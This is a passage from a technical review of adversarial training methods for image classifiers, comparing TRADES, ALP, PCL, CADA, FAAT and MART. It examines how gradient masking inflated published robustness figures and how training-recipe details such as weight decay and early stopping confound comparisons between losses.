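| PCL | 89.16 | 32.32 | 17.04 | 4.39 | 0.28 |

The published ranking is most trustworthy for the first three networks, which share the WRN-34-10 architecture and each lost about three points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their order is unchanged. TRADES is the most robust and has the lowest clean accuracy, standard adversarial training is the least robust and has the highest, and TLA is between them on both measures.

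Levi and colleagues' TRADES baseline has exactly the same clean and AutoAttack scores as the TRADES row, which also suggests that they compared DIAL with the public network instead of retraining TRADES.

ATDA came last in the three-way comparison, but its score fell the least under the stronger attacks, by only 1.6 points. The original result therefore holds for that network at that budget. However, other groups couldn't reproduce it, and ATDA did badly at 8/255.

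Feature scattering (Zhang and Wang, 2019) is related to the alignment losses. It generates its training images by pushing the features of attacked images as far as possible from those of clean ones. It had the highest reported accuracy of the five networks at about 8/255, but under AutoAttack its accuracy was seven points below that of standard adversarial training. The results of the individual attacks show why PGD had missed this. AutoAttack's cross-entropy gradient attack left 64.42% of images correctly classified, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 59.12%. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, it is a warning sign of gradient masking. Targeted APGD-DLR lowered accuracy the most, to 37.29%. An untargeted attack on the same kind of loss left 48.96%, so trying the wrong classes one at a time accounted for much of the difference.

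Failures of this size were common at the time. Of the 49 networks without randomness that Croce and Hein tested, 13 lost more than 10 points and eight lost more than 30.

### Which PCL network failed

Croce and Hein describe the PCL model as a publicly available ResNet-110. Its clean accuracy of 89.16% and reported robust accuracy of 32.32% match none of the main CIFAR-10 results in the PCL paper by Mustafa and colleagues, which lists clean accuracies of 90.45% to 91.89%, depending on the type of training. It is unclear whether the released network had any adversarial training.

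The 0.28% result shows that a released PCL network had essentially no robustness at 8/255. It doesn't directly test the PGD-trained network with a reported 46.7%, which might have kept some real robustness. But it is a good reason not to rely on the 46.7%, or on the 69.4% at 4/255, because both came from the same research group's PGD tests.

Plain PGD on the cross-entropy was enough to reduce the released network's accuracy to 4.39%, provided the steps were large. Large steps usually make PGD slightly less effective, as in the rows for TRADES and standard adversarial training. Croce and Hein suggest that when large steps help this much, the defence has made the loss surface unsuitable for following gradients, and PGD succeeds as a sort of informed random search.

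### Why PCL's own checks missed this

Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of $\epsilon/10$. Consider one pixel that starts at its original value. If $m$ of its ten steps go the wrong way, it ends at a distance of

$$\frac{10 - 2m}{10}\,\epsilon$$

from the start. It reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps agree. One wrong step leaves it at $0.8\epsilon$ and two leave it at $0.6\epsilon$. The random start makes this worse. Half of the pixels start on the wrong side of their original value, and those can't reach the opposite edge even if every step agrees.

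A short attack loses little strength on a smooth loss surface, because the gradient rarely changes sign. On a rugged surface the signs keep flipping, so the attack uses only part of its perturbation budget. Short attacks are therefore weakest on networks with rugged loss surfaces, where a strong attack is most needed.

The paper's checks for gradient masking could not make up for this. They mostly test whether the results fall in the expected order, such as PGD beating FGSM, and weak attacks can also produce that order. The PGD-trained network's accuracy was 74.9% under FGSM, 46.7% under PGD, and 88.8% on PGD images made on a different network. These results don't rule out a better attack that would reduce accuracy much further.

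A stronger black-box test might not have revealed the problem either. Square Attack reduced the released network's accuracy to 33.91%, slightly above its reported white-box accuracy of 32.32%, so the black-box attack would still have looked weaker than the white-box one, as expected. The attack on the joint loss changed what PGD maximised but apparently not how far it could move the input.

### CADA's main results

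Hou and colleagues tested CADA at the usual CIFAR budget of 0.031 with 20-step attacks. BIM and PGD differ only in PGD's random start.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | FGSM (%) | BIM (%) | PGD (%) | CIFAR-100: clean (%) | BIM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.66 | 25.65 | 9.26 | 7.31 | 72.46 | 11.15 | 9.16 |
| Clean and PGD images | 86.28 | 63.05 | 33.18 | 48.96 | 57.58 | 19.82 | 27.91 |
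| ALP | 83.82 | 62.07 | 33.51 | 53.21 | 58.20 | 22.02 | 28.96 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 69.54 | 40.50 | 54.85 | 59.32 | 25.92 | 29.29 |
| CADA | 86.55 | 73.93 | 71.31 | 71.59 | 67.81 | 26.73 | 29.42 |

On CIFAR-10, CADA beats TRADES by almost 17 points under PGD. CADA's accuracy also holds steady under BIM, while TRADES falls from 54.85% under PGD to 40.50% under BIM. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that CADA generalises to other attacks.

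That fall is better evidence of a problem with the attacks than of a weakness in TRADES. PGD failed to find adversarial examples for at least 14% of the test images, even though BIM found them within the same budget. For ALP the share is at least 19%. Attacks this similar should give similar results if both run properly. The paper gives no step size for the CIFAR-10 tests, so different step sizes are one possible cause of the gap.

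On MNIST the paper does state the settings, 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 for both attacks, and the gap remains. The network trained on clean and PGD images scored 71.87% under BIM and 94.56% under PGD. PGD's random start may partly explain the gap here. A pixel can move 0.4 in total, but the allowed range is 0.6 wide, so two thirds of the pixels start too far from one edge to reach it. BIM starts each pixel in the middle of the range, so it can reach either edge.

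The undefended network's result is another reason to doubt the tests. It kept 7.31% accuracy under PGD at 0.031. Song and colleagues reduced their undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.5% with half that budget, and even the PCL paper's attack, with ten short steps, reduced an undefended network to 0.01%. The architectures differ, but ordinary training provides so little protection that an attack which leaves 7% accuracy is probably missing adversarial examples that are easy to find.

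CADA's own row has some odd features as well:

- Its accuracy under PGD was 73.8% at 4/255 and 71.6% at about 8/255, apparently for the same network. PCL's reported accuracy fell by more than 20 points over nearly the same range. An attack that gains so little from twice the budget may have stalled.
- Twenty steps of PGD took only 2.3 points more than the single step of FGSM. For TRADES the difference was almost 15 points.
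- The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tables scored 59.53% under AutoAttack, using a larger architecture and additional training data. CADA would have beaten it by 12 points with a ResNet-18.

None of this proves that CADA masks gradients. But these attacks clearly didn't work properly on the networks it beat, and its lead shrinks to 0.1 points under PGD and 0.8 under BIM on CIFAR-100. Its eight-point lead in clean accuracy there is a stronger result because it doesn't depend on an attack.

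Croce and Hein's tables don't include CADA, so they don't show whether its published ranking holds under stronger attacks. Results for the most similar methods are mixed. The Wasserstein version of AFD was 22 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, while DIAL-KL kept a small lead over TRADES.

### The breaking of adversarial logit pairing

ALP was the first of the pairing losses to fail an outside test. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, against a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced this to 0.6% in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. The network returned the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

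The attack was ordinary PGD with more steps. Raising the step count from 20, the default in the released evaluation code, to 100 already lowered accuracy a lot, and the final version ran for up to 1,000 steps. The ALP network's loss surface around an image was sometimes bumpier and lower than an undefended network's, so the attack needed more steps, but it still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model and replied that their published numbers came from other models, which they had not released.

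Engstrom and colleagues also point out that ALP departs from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. It keeps a classification loss on clean images, and on ImageNet it trains against targeted attacks. A targeted attack minimises the loss for one wrong class, whereas the min-max problem requires the perturbation that maximises the loss for the true class.

A single broken network doesn't show that the pairing term is useless. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the ImageNet model was trained without the mix of clean and attacked images that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend. Mosbach and colleagues trained networks with and without ALP on three datasets and attacked each network with many restarts and larger steps. The table gives accuracy under their strongest attack, with a budget of 0.3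 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training images | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half attacked | 88.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Half attacked, with ALP | 89.9 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| All attacked | 88.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| All attacked, with ALP | 85.7 | 6.4 | 16.5 |

ALP added three or four points on the harder datasets when half of the training images were clean, but brought no meaningful gain when all of them were attacked. Each score comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two mean little. On Tiny ImageNet, attacking every training image improved robustness more than adding ALP to the mix of clean and attacked images. Mosbach and colleagues also leave open whether the remaining gain is real or comes from a distorted loss surface. The ALP model that Kannan and colleagues released for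 Tiny ImageNet dropped from 31.8% under the default attack to 3.6% under a stronger one.

The variants that need less computation did much worse. Clean logit pairing, which pulls the logits of random clean images together, fell from 62.4% to 4.1% on MNIST. Logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, fell from 70.6% to 5.0%. A single run with larger steps and 200 iterations only reduced logit squeezing to 39.0%; reaching 5.0% took 10,000 random restarts. The high MNIST scores that Kannan and colleagues obtained without adversarial training were therefore probably due to gradient masking.

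### When TRADES masks gradients

TRADES also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and it sometimes fails in the same way. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* describes two ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seed. The normal run scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other scored higher under PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced its accuracy to 12.2% on its own, so PGD was clearly failing because the model's gradients were misleading.

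The researchers counted a run as unstable when its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at $\beta = 1$, seven of ten at $\beta = 3$ and none at $\beta = 6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs was unstable at $\beta = 1$ and none were at $\beta = 3$ or $\beta = 6$. The public TRADES network in the AutoAttack table used $\beta = 6$ on CIFAR-10 and shows no sign of instability.

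To see when a run goes wrong, they tracked a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). With $g$ for the gradient of the classification loss at the attacked image $x'$, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x') = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x' - x,\; g\rangle.$$

FOSC estimates how much more the loss could rise if the gradient stayed the same across the whole perturbation budget. It is zero when every pixel sits at the edge that its gradient points to, which means the attack has converged. A sudden rise in FOSC means PGD has stopped finding good adversarial examples. FOSC is also zero when the gradient itself vanishes, so it would not detect gradient masking caused by saturated probabilities.

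In the unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply within an epoch, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. The gap between accuracy on clean and attacked training images shrank, and in some epochs the network classified the attacked images better than the clean ones. The gradient of the KL term spiked, but that of the clean cross-entropy stayed fairly steady. The researchers suggest that the network overfits to the KL attack and reaches a state where gradient-based attacks can no longer change the logits much.

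Researchers commonly pick the best epoch by its accuracy under PGD, which favours the masked epochs because they score higher. The paper's remedy is to reject any epoch with a high FOSC and add Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next one. With the same seeds, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from an average of 12.9% to 20.0%, matching normal runs. A PGD score alone is therefore not enough to judge the robustness of a TRADES baseline on CIFAR-100 with a small $\beta$.

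### Attacks through the hidden layers

PGD and AutoAttack target the network's final scores. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu asked whether the hidden layers are easier to attack. They train a small classifier on the features of one hidden layer, leaving the defended network unchanged, then run PGD to increase that classifier's loss. If the altered features carry through the remaining layers, the network's final answer changes too.

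Yu and colleagues attacked the hidden layers of seven published defences that had reported high accuracy under PGD, including PCL and feature scattering. Images made by attacking an earlier block of layers often fooled the whole network, even where 100 steps of PGD on the final output had failed. They conclude that a flat loss at the output doesn't imply that the hidden features are stable. Their full attack, LAFEAT, combines the hidden-layer losses with momentum, a shrinking step size and targeted losses. It matched the best result on the public leaderboard for attacks on the TRADES CIFAR-10 network.

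Testing with an adapted attack matters for any method that changes how the last layers turn features into a prediction, as ANCRA does with reverse attention. Zhou and colleagues report 59.70% robust accuracy for ANCRA under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, but their adapted attack on WRN-34-10 left ANCRA only 1.2 points ahead.

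## What happens when one loss is swapped for another in the same training recipe?

Replacing standard adversarial training with TRADES while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed usually raises robust accuracy under strong attacks by one or two points and lowers clean accuracy by about as much. Changing the weight decay or the epoch at which training stops can have a larger effect, moving robust accuracy by three to eight points.

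None of the studies described here trains TRADES, ATDA, CADA and PCL under one recipe. The closest comparison for ATDA is by Levi and colleagues, who ran it alongside standard adversarial training and TRADES. All the scores for CADA and PCL come from networks trained by the methods' inventors. Most of the controlled evidence therefore concerns TRADES and its close relatives.

### What a fair swap holds fixed

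A fair swap changes the loss and keeps the following the same:

- the network
- the training data, including any extra or generated images
- the training attack, with its budget, number of steps and the loss it maximises
- the schedule, which covers the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and number of epochs
- the rule for choosing a checkpoint, meaning a copy of the network saved during training
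- the effort spent on tuning each loss
- the test attack

Two losses may need different learning rates, so identical settings can favour the loss they were first chosen for. In that case, it is fairer to spend equal effort tuning each loss. Choosing a shared batch size is especially difficult with ATDA, because its penalties compare statistics of a whole batch. A comparison also needs repeated runs, because networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds score differently.

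Papers have rarely used the same training recipe. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 methods. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, and weight decay varied by a factor of five. The original TRADES used 76 epochs and batches of 128, while the triplet method TLA used 80 epochs and batches of 50.

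### FAAT against TRADES and ALP

The FAAT paper compares three alignment losses with standard adversarial training, all on WRN-34-10. Yin and colleagues trained for 100 epochs against ten-step PGD at 8/255. The AutoAttack figures come from a later table in the paper.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100: clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
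| Standard adversarial training | 85.23 | 48.93 | 32.36 | 60.29 | 26.84 | 12.60 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 82.64 | 51.14 | 46.17 | 62.37 | 25.31 | 22.24 |
| ALP | 84.01 | 54.96 | 44.96 | 55.60 | 28.28 | 22.60 |
| FAAT | 86.74 | 55.18 | 52.13 | 62.58 | 30.22 | 27.87 |

FAAT scores highest in every column, but the order of the other methods depends on the dataset and the attack. On CIFAR-10, TRADES has the lowest clean accuracy but beats standard adversarial training under PGD-20. On CIFAR-100, TRADES has higher clean accuracy than standard adversarial training but does worse under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, TRADES scores far higher than standard adversarial training on both datasets.

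However, the baselines look too weak. The accuracy of standard adversarial training falls by more than 16 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and by more than half on CIFAR-100. When Croce and Hein tested the same architecture with AutoAttack, standard adversarial training kept 44.04% accuracy and the public TRADES network kept 53.08%. That TRADES result is seven points above the TRADES run here and one point above FAAT, so FAAT's six-point lead over TRADES depends on an unusually poor TRADES run.

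The two tables also give different results for the same methods. On CIFAR-10, TRADES has 82.64% clean accuracy in the earlier table and 85.05% in the later one. ALP's clean accuracy rises from 84.01% to 86.45%, while its accuracy under PGD-20 falls from 54.96% to 53.12%. Yin and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs or how they chose the checkpoint. FAAT's lead over ALP under PGD-20 is 0.2 points in the earlier table and 2.1 in the later one, so the earlier comparison can't establish which method is better.

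The ranking also depends on the attack budget used in testing. On CIFAR-10, under 50-step PGD at 4/255, FAAT scored 73.3%, ALP 72.8% and TRADES 72.3%. At 16/255 the order reversed, with TRADES at 24.1%, ALP at 23.0% and FAAT at 22.7%.

Another swap in the paper changes only what the discriminator predicts, so its effect is easier to interpret. Replacing a discriminator that outputs "clean" or "attacked" with one that also predicts the class raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.85% to 52.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.51% to 27.87% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 but fell by 3.2 on CIFAR-10. The larger robustness gain on CIFAR-100 fits the argument for predicting the class, since CIFAR-100 has more classes for a two-way discriminator to confuse.

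Yin and colleagues also added their penalty to the other losses. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.2% to 55.0% for TRADES and from 53.1% to 56.3% for ALP, while clean accuracy fell by about two points in both cases. Adding a penalty differs from swapping one for another because the combined loss has an extra weight to tune. The table for these combinations reports no attack stronger than PGD-20, which had badly overstated the baselines' robustness.

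### When training stops

Training for too long may explain FAAT's weak baselines. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that overfitting harms adversarial training much more than ordinary training. Robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen from 56.8% to 48.6% on CIFAR-10 under PGD, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet at 4/255.

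TRADES also overfits. Its public code stops one epoch after the learning rate drops, but when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end of a longer schedule, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. Comparing the best TRADES checkpoint with the last checkpoint of standard adversarial training would therefore put TRADES seven points ahead, and nearly all of that lead would come from stopping the two runs at different points.

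With early stopping for both methods, standard adversarial training reached 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains from almost all recent improvements to adversarial training. They chose the checkpoint for the 57.7% result by its accuracy on the test set, so information from the test images influenced the choice, but the effect is probably small. In a separate experiment with a smaller network, choosing the checkpoint with 1,000 held-out training images lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

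A bigger weakness of the tie with TRADES is that the recipes still differed. Pang and colleagues point out that Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, while the TRADES code uses 0.0002. The recipes also differed in batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using either statistics from the current batch or stored averages. TRADES uses the stored averages when it generates the training attacks, while Rice and colleagues used the current batch.

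### Weight decay against the choice of loss

Weight decay shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each update. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with both losses and several values of weight decay, so the effect of the loss can be compared with that of weight decay. The runs compared here are those that used current-batch statistics and a budget of 8/255.

| Weight decay | Standard: clean (%) | Standard: AutoAttack (%) | TRADES: clean (%) | TRADES: AutoAttack (%) |
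|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 48.72 | 84.50 | 50.94 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 52.19 | 84.04 | 53.83 |

Switching from standard adversarial training to TRADES adds 2.2 points of robust accuracy at a weight decay of 0.0002 and 1.6 points at 0.0005. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 adds 3.5 points to standard adversarial training and 2.9 to TRADES. TRADES trained with the smaller weight decay would therefore appear more than a point worse than standard adversarial training with the larger one. The comparison by Rice and colleagues has this mismatch.

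TRADES still leads on the larger WRN-34-20, but the lead shrinks to one point at a weight decay of 0.0005, and clean accuracy is 1.1 points lower. Pang and colleagues report that the larger weight decay raises TRADES's AutoAttack accuracy by about four points, but only one of their WRN-34-20 comparisons shows a gain that large. On WRN-34-10, the gain is between two and three points.

Weight decay is easy to overlook because it hardly affects clean accuracy. As it increased from 0.0001 to 0.0005, the AutoAttack accuracy of standard adversarial training rose from 46.4% to 52.2%, while clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points. With a smaller weight decay, the network learned faster at first but overfit sooner. The larger value still produced a more robust network when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate early enough to avoid overfitting.

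The weight decay setting may matter even more for PCL, because little else limits how far a network can lower PCL's loss by scaling up its features.

Other settings had effects of a similar size. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 images without changing the learning rate lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.6% to 50.2% on WRN-34-10. Raising the learning rate in proportion increased it to 55.5%. Using stored averages in batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.3 points, so part of the clean accuracy attributed to a loss could come from this setting.

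A change can also reduce robustness more than the test attack shows. Weakening the training attack in the early epochs raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.5% to 86.5%. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points under ten-step PGD, but by 1.9 points under AutoAttack.

### TRADES, MART and standard training in one setup

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) meet most of the conditions for a fair swap. They trained a WRN-28-10 with each of three losses, using the same schedule and weight decay and choosing checkpoints on held-out images. They repeated the comparison with 500,000 additional images labelled by a separate classifier. Their test combines two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks with a third attack that targets each wrong class. On a published network, it gave a robust accuracy of 53.38%, almost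 the same as AutoAttack's 53.42%.

| Training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Clean, extra images (%) | Robust, extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 90.45 | 58.25 |

Gowal and colleagues trained the standard version ten times, and its robust accuracy had a spread of ±0.23 points. The 1.1-point gain from TRADES is nearly five times that spread. TRADES and MART were each trained only twice, and the table gives the run that did better on the held-out images. If scores are normally distributed, taking the better of two runs adds a little over half the spread on average, or 0.13 points, which is too little to explain the gain. Clean accuracy varied much more between runs, by ±1.20 points. The two-point drop in clean accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone is less than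 twice that spread, but the drop with extra images is ten times the corresponding spread of ±0.25.

MART ties with TRADES when both are trained only on CIFAR-10, and loses its advantage when extra images are available. The original MART paper, by Wang and colleagues, reported MART about two points ahead of TRADES under PGD-20 on the larger network. Gowal and colleagues found that MART tends to cause moderate gradient masking against attacks like PGD-20. In their most extreme example, the accuracy of a WRN-70-16 trained with extra images fell from 71.08% under PGD-20 to 60.63% under stronger attacks.

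### Separating the loss from the training attack

Swapping standard adversarial training for TRADES normally changes both the loss and the attack used to generate training images, because TRADES trains on images that maximise the KL divergence. Gowal and colleagues separated the two changes by combining each training loss with three kinds of attack. One of these, the margin attack, maximises the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score.

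| Training attack maximises | Standard: clean (%) | Standard: robust (%) | TRADES: clean (%) | TRADES: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.85 | 50.80 | 83.01 | 52.76 |
| KL divergence | 88.21 | 48.53 | 82.74 | 51.91 |
| Margin | 85.12 | 48.79 | 81.60 | 51.28 |

When both training runs use the cross-entropy attack, the TRADES loss raises robust accuracy by 2.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8. When both use the KL attack, it raises robust accuracy by 3.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.5. The effect of the loss therefore depends on the attack.

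The KL attack works better with TRADES than with standard adversarial training. It doesn't use the label, so when the model misclassifies an example, the attack can sometimes push the prediction toward the correct class. This gives standard adversarial training an easy example, which would explain why its clean accuracy rises to 88.21% while its robustness falls.

Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, TRADES also does slightly better with the usual cross-entropy attack than with the KL attack. With extra images, the KL attack does better, reaching 59.45% robust accuracy compared with 58.98% for cross-entropy. Both gaps are less than one percentage point, so they are weak grounds for preferring either attack.

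The ranking of the six versions depends on the attack used to test them. Standard adversarial training with the margin attack scored highest, at 54.72%, under a 40-step PGD attack on the margin loss. Under the stronger attacks, its score fell by six points and it ranked second to last.

Most tests of the distribution-matching losses do not separate the effect of the loss from that of the rest of the training recipe. PATDA, which pairs ATDA's penalties with PGD images, was an attempt to do so, but the original experiments and the later replication gave different results.

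### Tuning the baseline

Standard adversarial training has no weight like $\beta$ in TRADES, but its training budget can serve a similar purpose. Gowal and colleagues raised the budget during training by 20%, to 9.6/255, and still tested at 8/255. With CIFAR-10 alone, standard adversarial training then reached 83.60% clean and 51.81% robust accuracy, against 82.74% and 51.91% for TRADES, nearly closing the robustness gap. With the extra images, TRADES stayed 0.7 points ahead in robustness.

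They report that TRADES did not benefit in the same way from a larger budget, perhaps because $\beta$ already controls the trade-off. A paper that tunes $\beta$ carefully but leaves the baseline at its default budget therefore gives TRADES an advantage that has little to do with the KL term.

On CIFAR-10 alone, averaging the weights over the course of training added 1.4 points of robust accuracy to standard adversarial training, while switching to TRADES added 1.1. The 500,000 extra images added 7.6 points.

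The result of a swap can depend strongly on the network, as *Generalist++* (2025) shows. It compares several methods on CIFAR-10 under what it describes as unified settings, with TRADES at $\beta = 1$.

| Network | Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 84.32 | 48.29 | 44.37 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES, β = 1 | 87.88 | 45.58 | 40.32 |
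| WRN-32-10 | Standard adversarial training | 87.32 | 49.01 | 46.11 |
| WRN-32-10 | TRADES, β = 1 | 87.20 | 51.33 | 49.81 |

On the smaller network, TRADES gains 3.6 points of clean accuracy but loses four points under AutoAttack. On the larger one, clean accuracy is about the same and TRADES gains 3.7 points under AutoAttack. Noise is unlikely to explain these differences, since the reported spread between runs is below half a point. The results do not contradict the earlier studies, which mostly used $\beta = 6$, but they mean that a TRADES baseline is well defined only when its $\beta$ and network are specified.

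### Squared error in place of the KL divergence

A smaller swap keeps the structure of TRADES and changes only how it measures the difference between predictions. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, replace the KL divergence with the squared error between probabilities:

$$\|p(x)-p(x')\|_2^2 = \sum_k \big(p_k(x)-p_k(x')\big)^2.$$

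Their reason is that the usual robust objective penalises changes in the predicted class probabilities within the budget. If the true probabilities change a little from $x$ to $x'$, a network that reproduces them exactly will not minimise that objective. They would prefer an objective that compares the prediction at $x'$ with the true probabilities at $x'$, which they call the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. Nobody knows the true probabilities for a photograph, so a network can't be trained on SCORE directly.

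A true distance metric gets around this. Let $R$ be the usual robust error measured with such a distance, and let $C$ be the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. The triangle inequality then gives

$$|R - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R + C.$$

$C$ doesn't depend on the network, so lowering $R$ lowers an upper limit on SCORE. But once $R$ falls below $C$, reducing it further raises the lower limit. This argument doesn't apply to the KL divergence, which is not symmetric and doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

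Distance metrics satisfied the theory but trained badly. In standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.1, the sum of absolute differences gave only 58.5% clean accuracy. Squared error worked much better. It is not a true metric, but Pang and colleagues prove a weaker version of the bound for it.

Swapping the loss also changes the gradient, which may matter as much as the theory behind the loss. In the earlier three-class example, the clean probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the attacked ones are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The KL divergence is 0.21, and its gradient pushes the attacked image's true-class logit up by 0.30. The squared error is 0.18, and its gradient pushes that logit up by a similar amount, 0.26.

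The KL penalty and squared error differ sharply when the attack succeeds completely. Suppose it moves a clean prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). The KL penalty is 4.45, and its gradient on the true-class logit has magnitude 0.97. The squared error is 1.88, close to its maximum of 2, but its gradient has magnitude only 0.04. Squared error therefore has little effect on training for the images the network gets most badly wrong, while KL divergence gives them heavy weight.

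Pang and colleagues tested standard adversarial training with both losses and found that the learning rate complicates the comparison. The KL loss here is the ordinary cross-entropy.

| Learning rate | KL: clean (%) | KL: PGD-10 (%) | Squared error: clean (%) | Squared error: PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.74 | 53.02 | 80.59 | 54.63 |
| 0.05 | 83.21 | 51.52 | 83.38 | 54.01 |
| 0.01 | 82.65 | 47.45 | 81.43 | 51.13 |

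Squared error gives higher accuracy under PGD at every learning rate, by 1.6 to 3.7 points. It lowers clean accuracy by two points at a learning rate of 0.1 but not at 0.05, so swapping the losses at only one learning rate could lead to either conclusion about whether squared error reduces clean accuracy.

Pang and colleagues used 0.1 for KL and 0.05 for squared error in the main comparison, and chose each checkpoint by its accuracy under an attack on its own loss. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

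| Training | Measure | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46 ± 0.41 | 48.39 ± 0.14 |
| Standard adversarial training | Squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14 | 49.41 ± 0.27 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | KL divergence | 81.47 ± 0.12 | 49.14 ± 0.16 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | Squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05 | 49.44 ± 0.35 |

With TRADES, clean accuracy rises by 2.0 points, far more than the spread between runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 0.3 points, less than the standard deviation of the squared-error runs, so five runs can't distinguish this gain from noise. With standard adversarial training, robustness rises by one point and clean accuracy doesn't clearly change.

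The choice of measure also changes how TRADES compares with standard adversarial training. With KL divergence, TRADES is 0.75 points more robust and a point less accurate on clean images. With squared error, the two methods are equally robust and TRADES is 1.4 points more accurate on clean images. So some of the apparent difference between them comes from how each responds to KL divergence.

Pang and colleagues then tried squared error in a larger recipe, with a WRN-28-10 and a million generated training images. The published KL network had 85.97% clean and 60.73% AutoAttack accuracy. Squared error at $\beta = 6$ averaged 86.64% and 60.78%, despite training for half as many epochs with batches half the size. Lowering $\beta$ to 3 raised clean accuracy to 88.60%, with AutoAttack accuracy nearly unchanged at 60.89%. About three quarters of the gain in clean accuracy therefore came from lowering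 $\beta$. The comparison includes no KL network at $\beta = 3$, so it is unclear whether squared error made it possible to lower $\beta$ without losing robustness, or whether the extra data would have allowed the same with KL.

### Changing the parts of the KL divergence

Cui and colleagues start from their split of the KL divergence into a cross-entropy on the attacked image and a weighted squared error on the clean one. Their generalised loss makes two changes:

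- The squared error sends gradients to both images, instead of only to the clean one.
- Its weights draw on the predictions for a whole class, instead of on the prediction for a single image.

The first change strengthens the push on the attacked image. In the three-class example, if the squared error keeps its original weights and also acts on the attacked image, it adds 0.25 to the ordinary upward push of 0.30 on that image's true-class logit, while the push on the clean image stays the same. AR-AT, by Waseda and colleagues, instead changes the balance by blocking the penalty's gradient to the clean image.

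The second change addresses the shrinking of the squared-error term when the clean prediction is confident. For a prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the largest original weight on any pair of classes is about 0.01, compared with 0.14 for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Class-level weights are instead calculated from the average prediction for the class, which also stops an unusual prediction from determining its own weights. If that average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the largest weight is 0.14 even for the confident image.

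Both changes alter the penalty's strength as well as its form, so a fair swap would have to retune $\beta$ for the ordinary KL loss too. Cui and colleagues report record robustness on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. Rankings there don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the entries also differ in network size, training data and length of training.

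## Why does alignment cost clean accuracy, and what reduces the cost?

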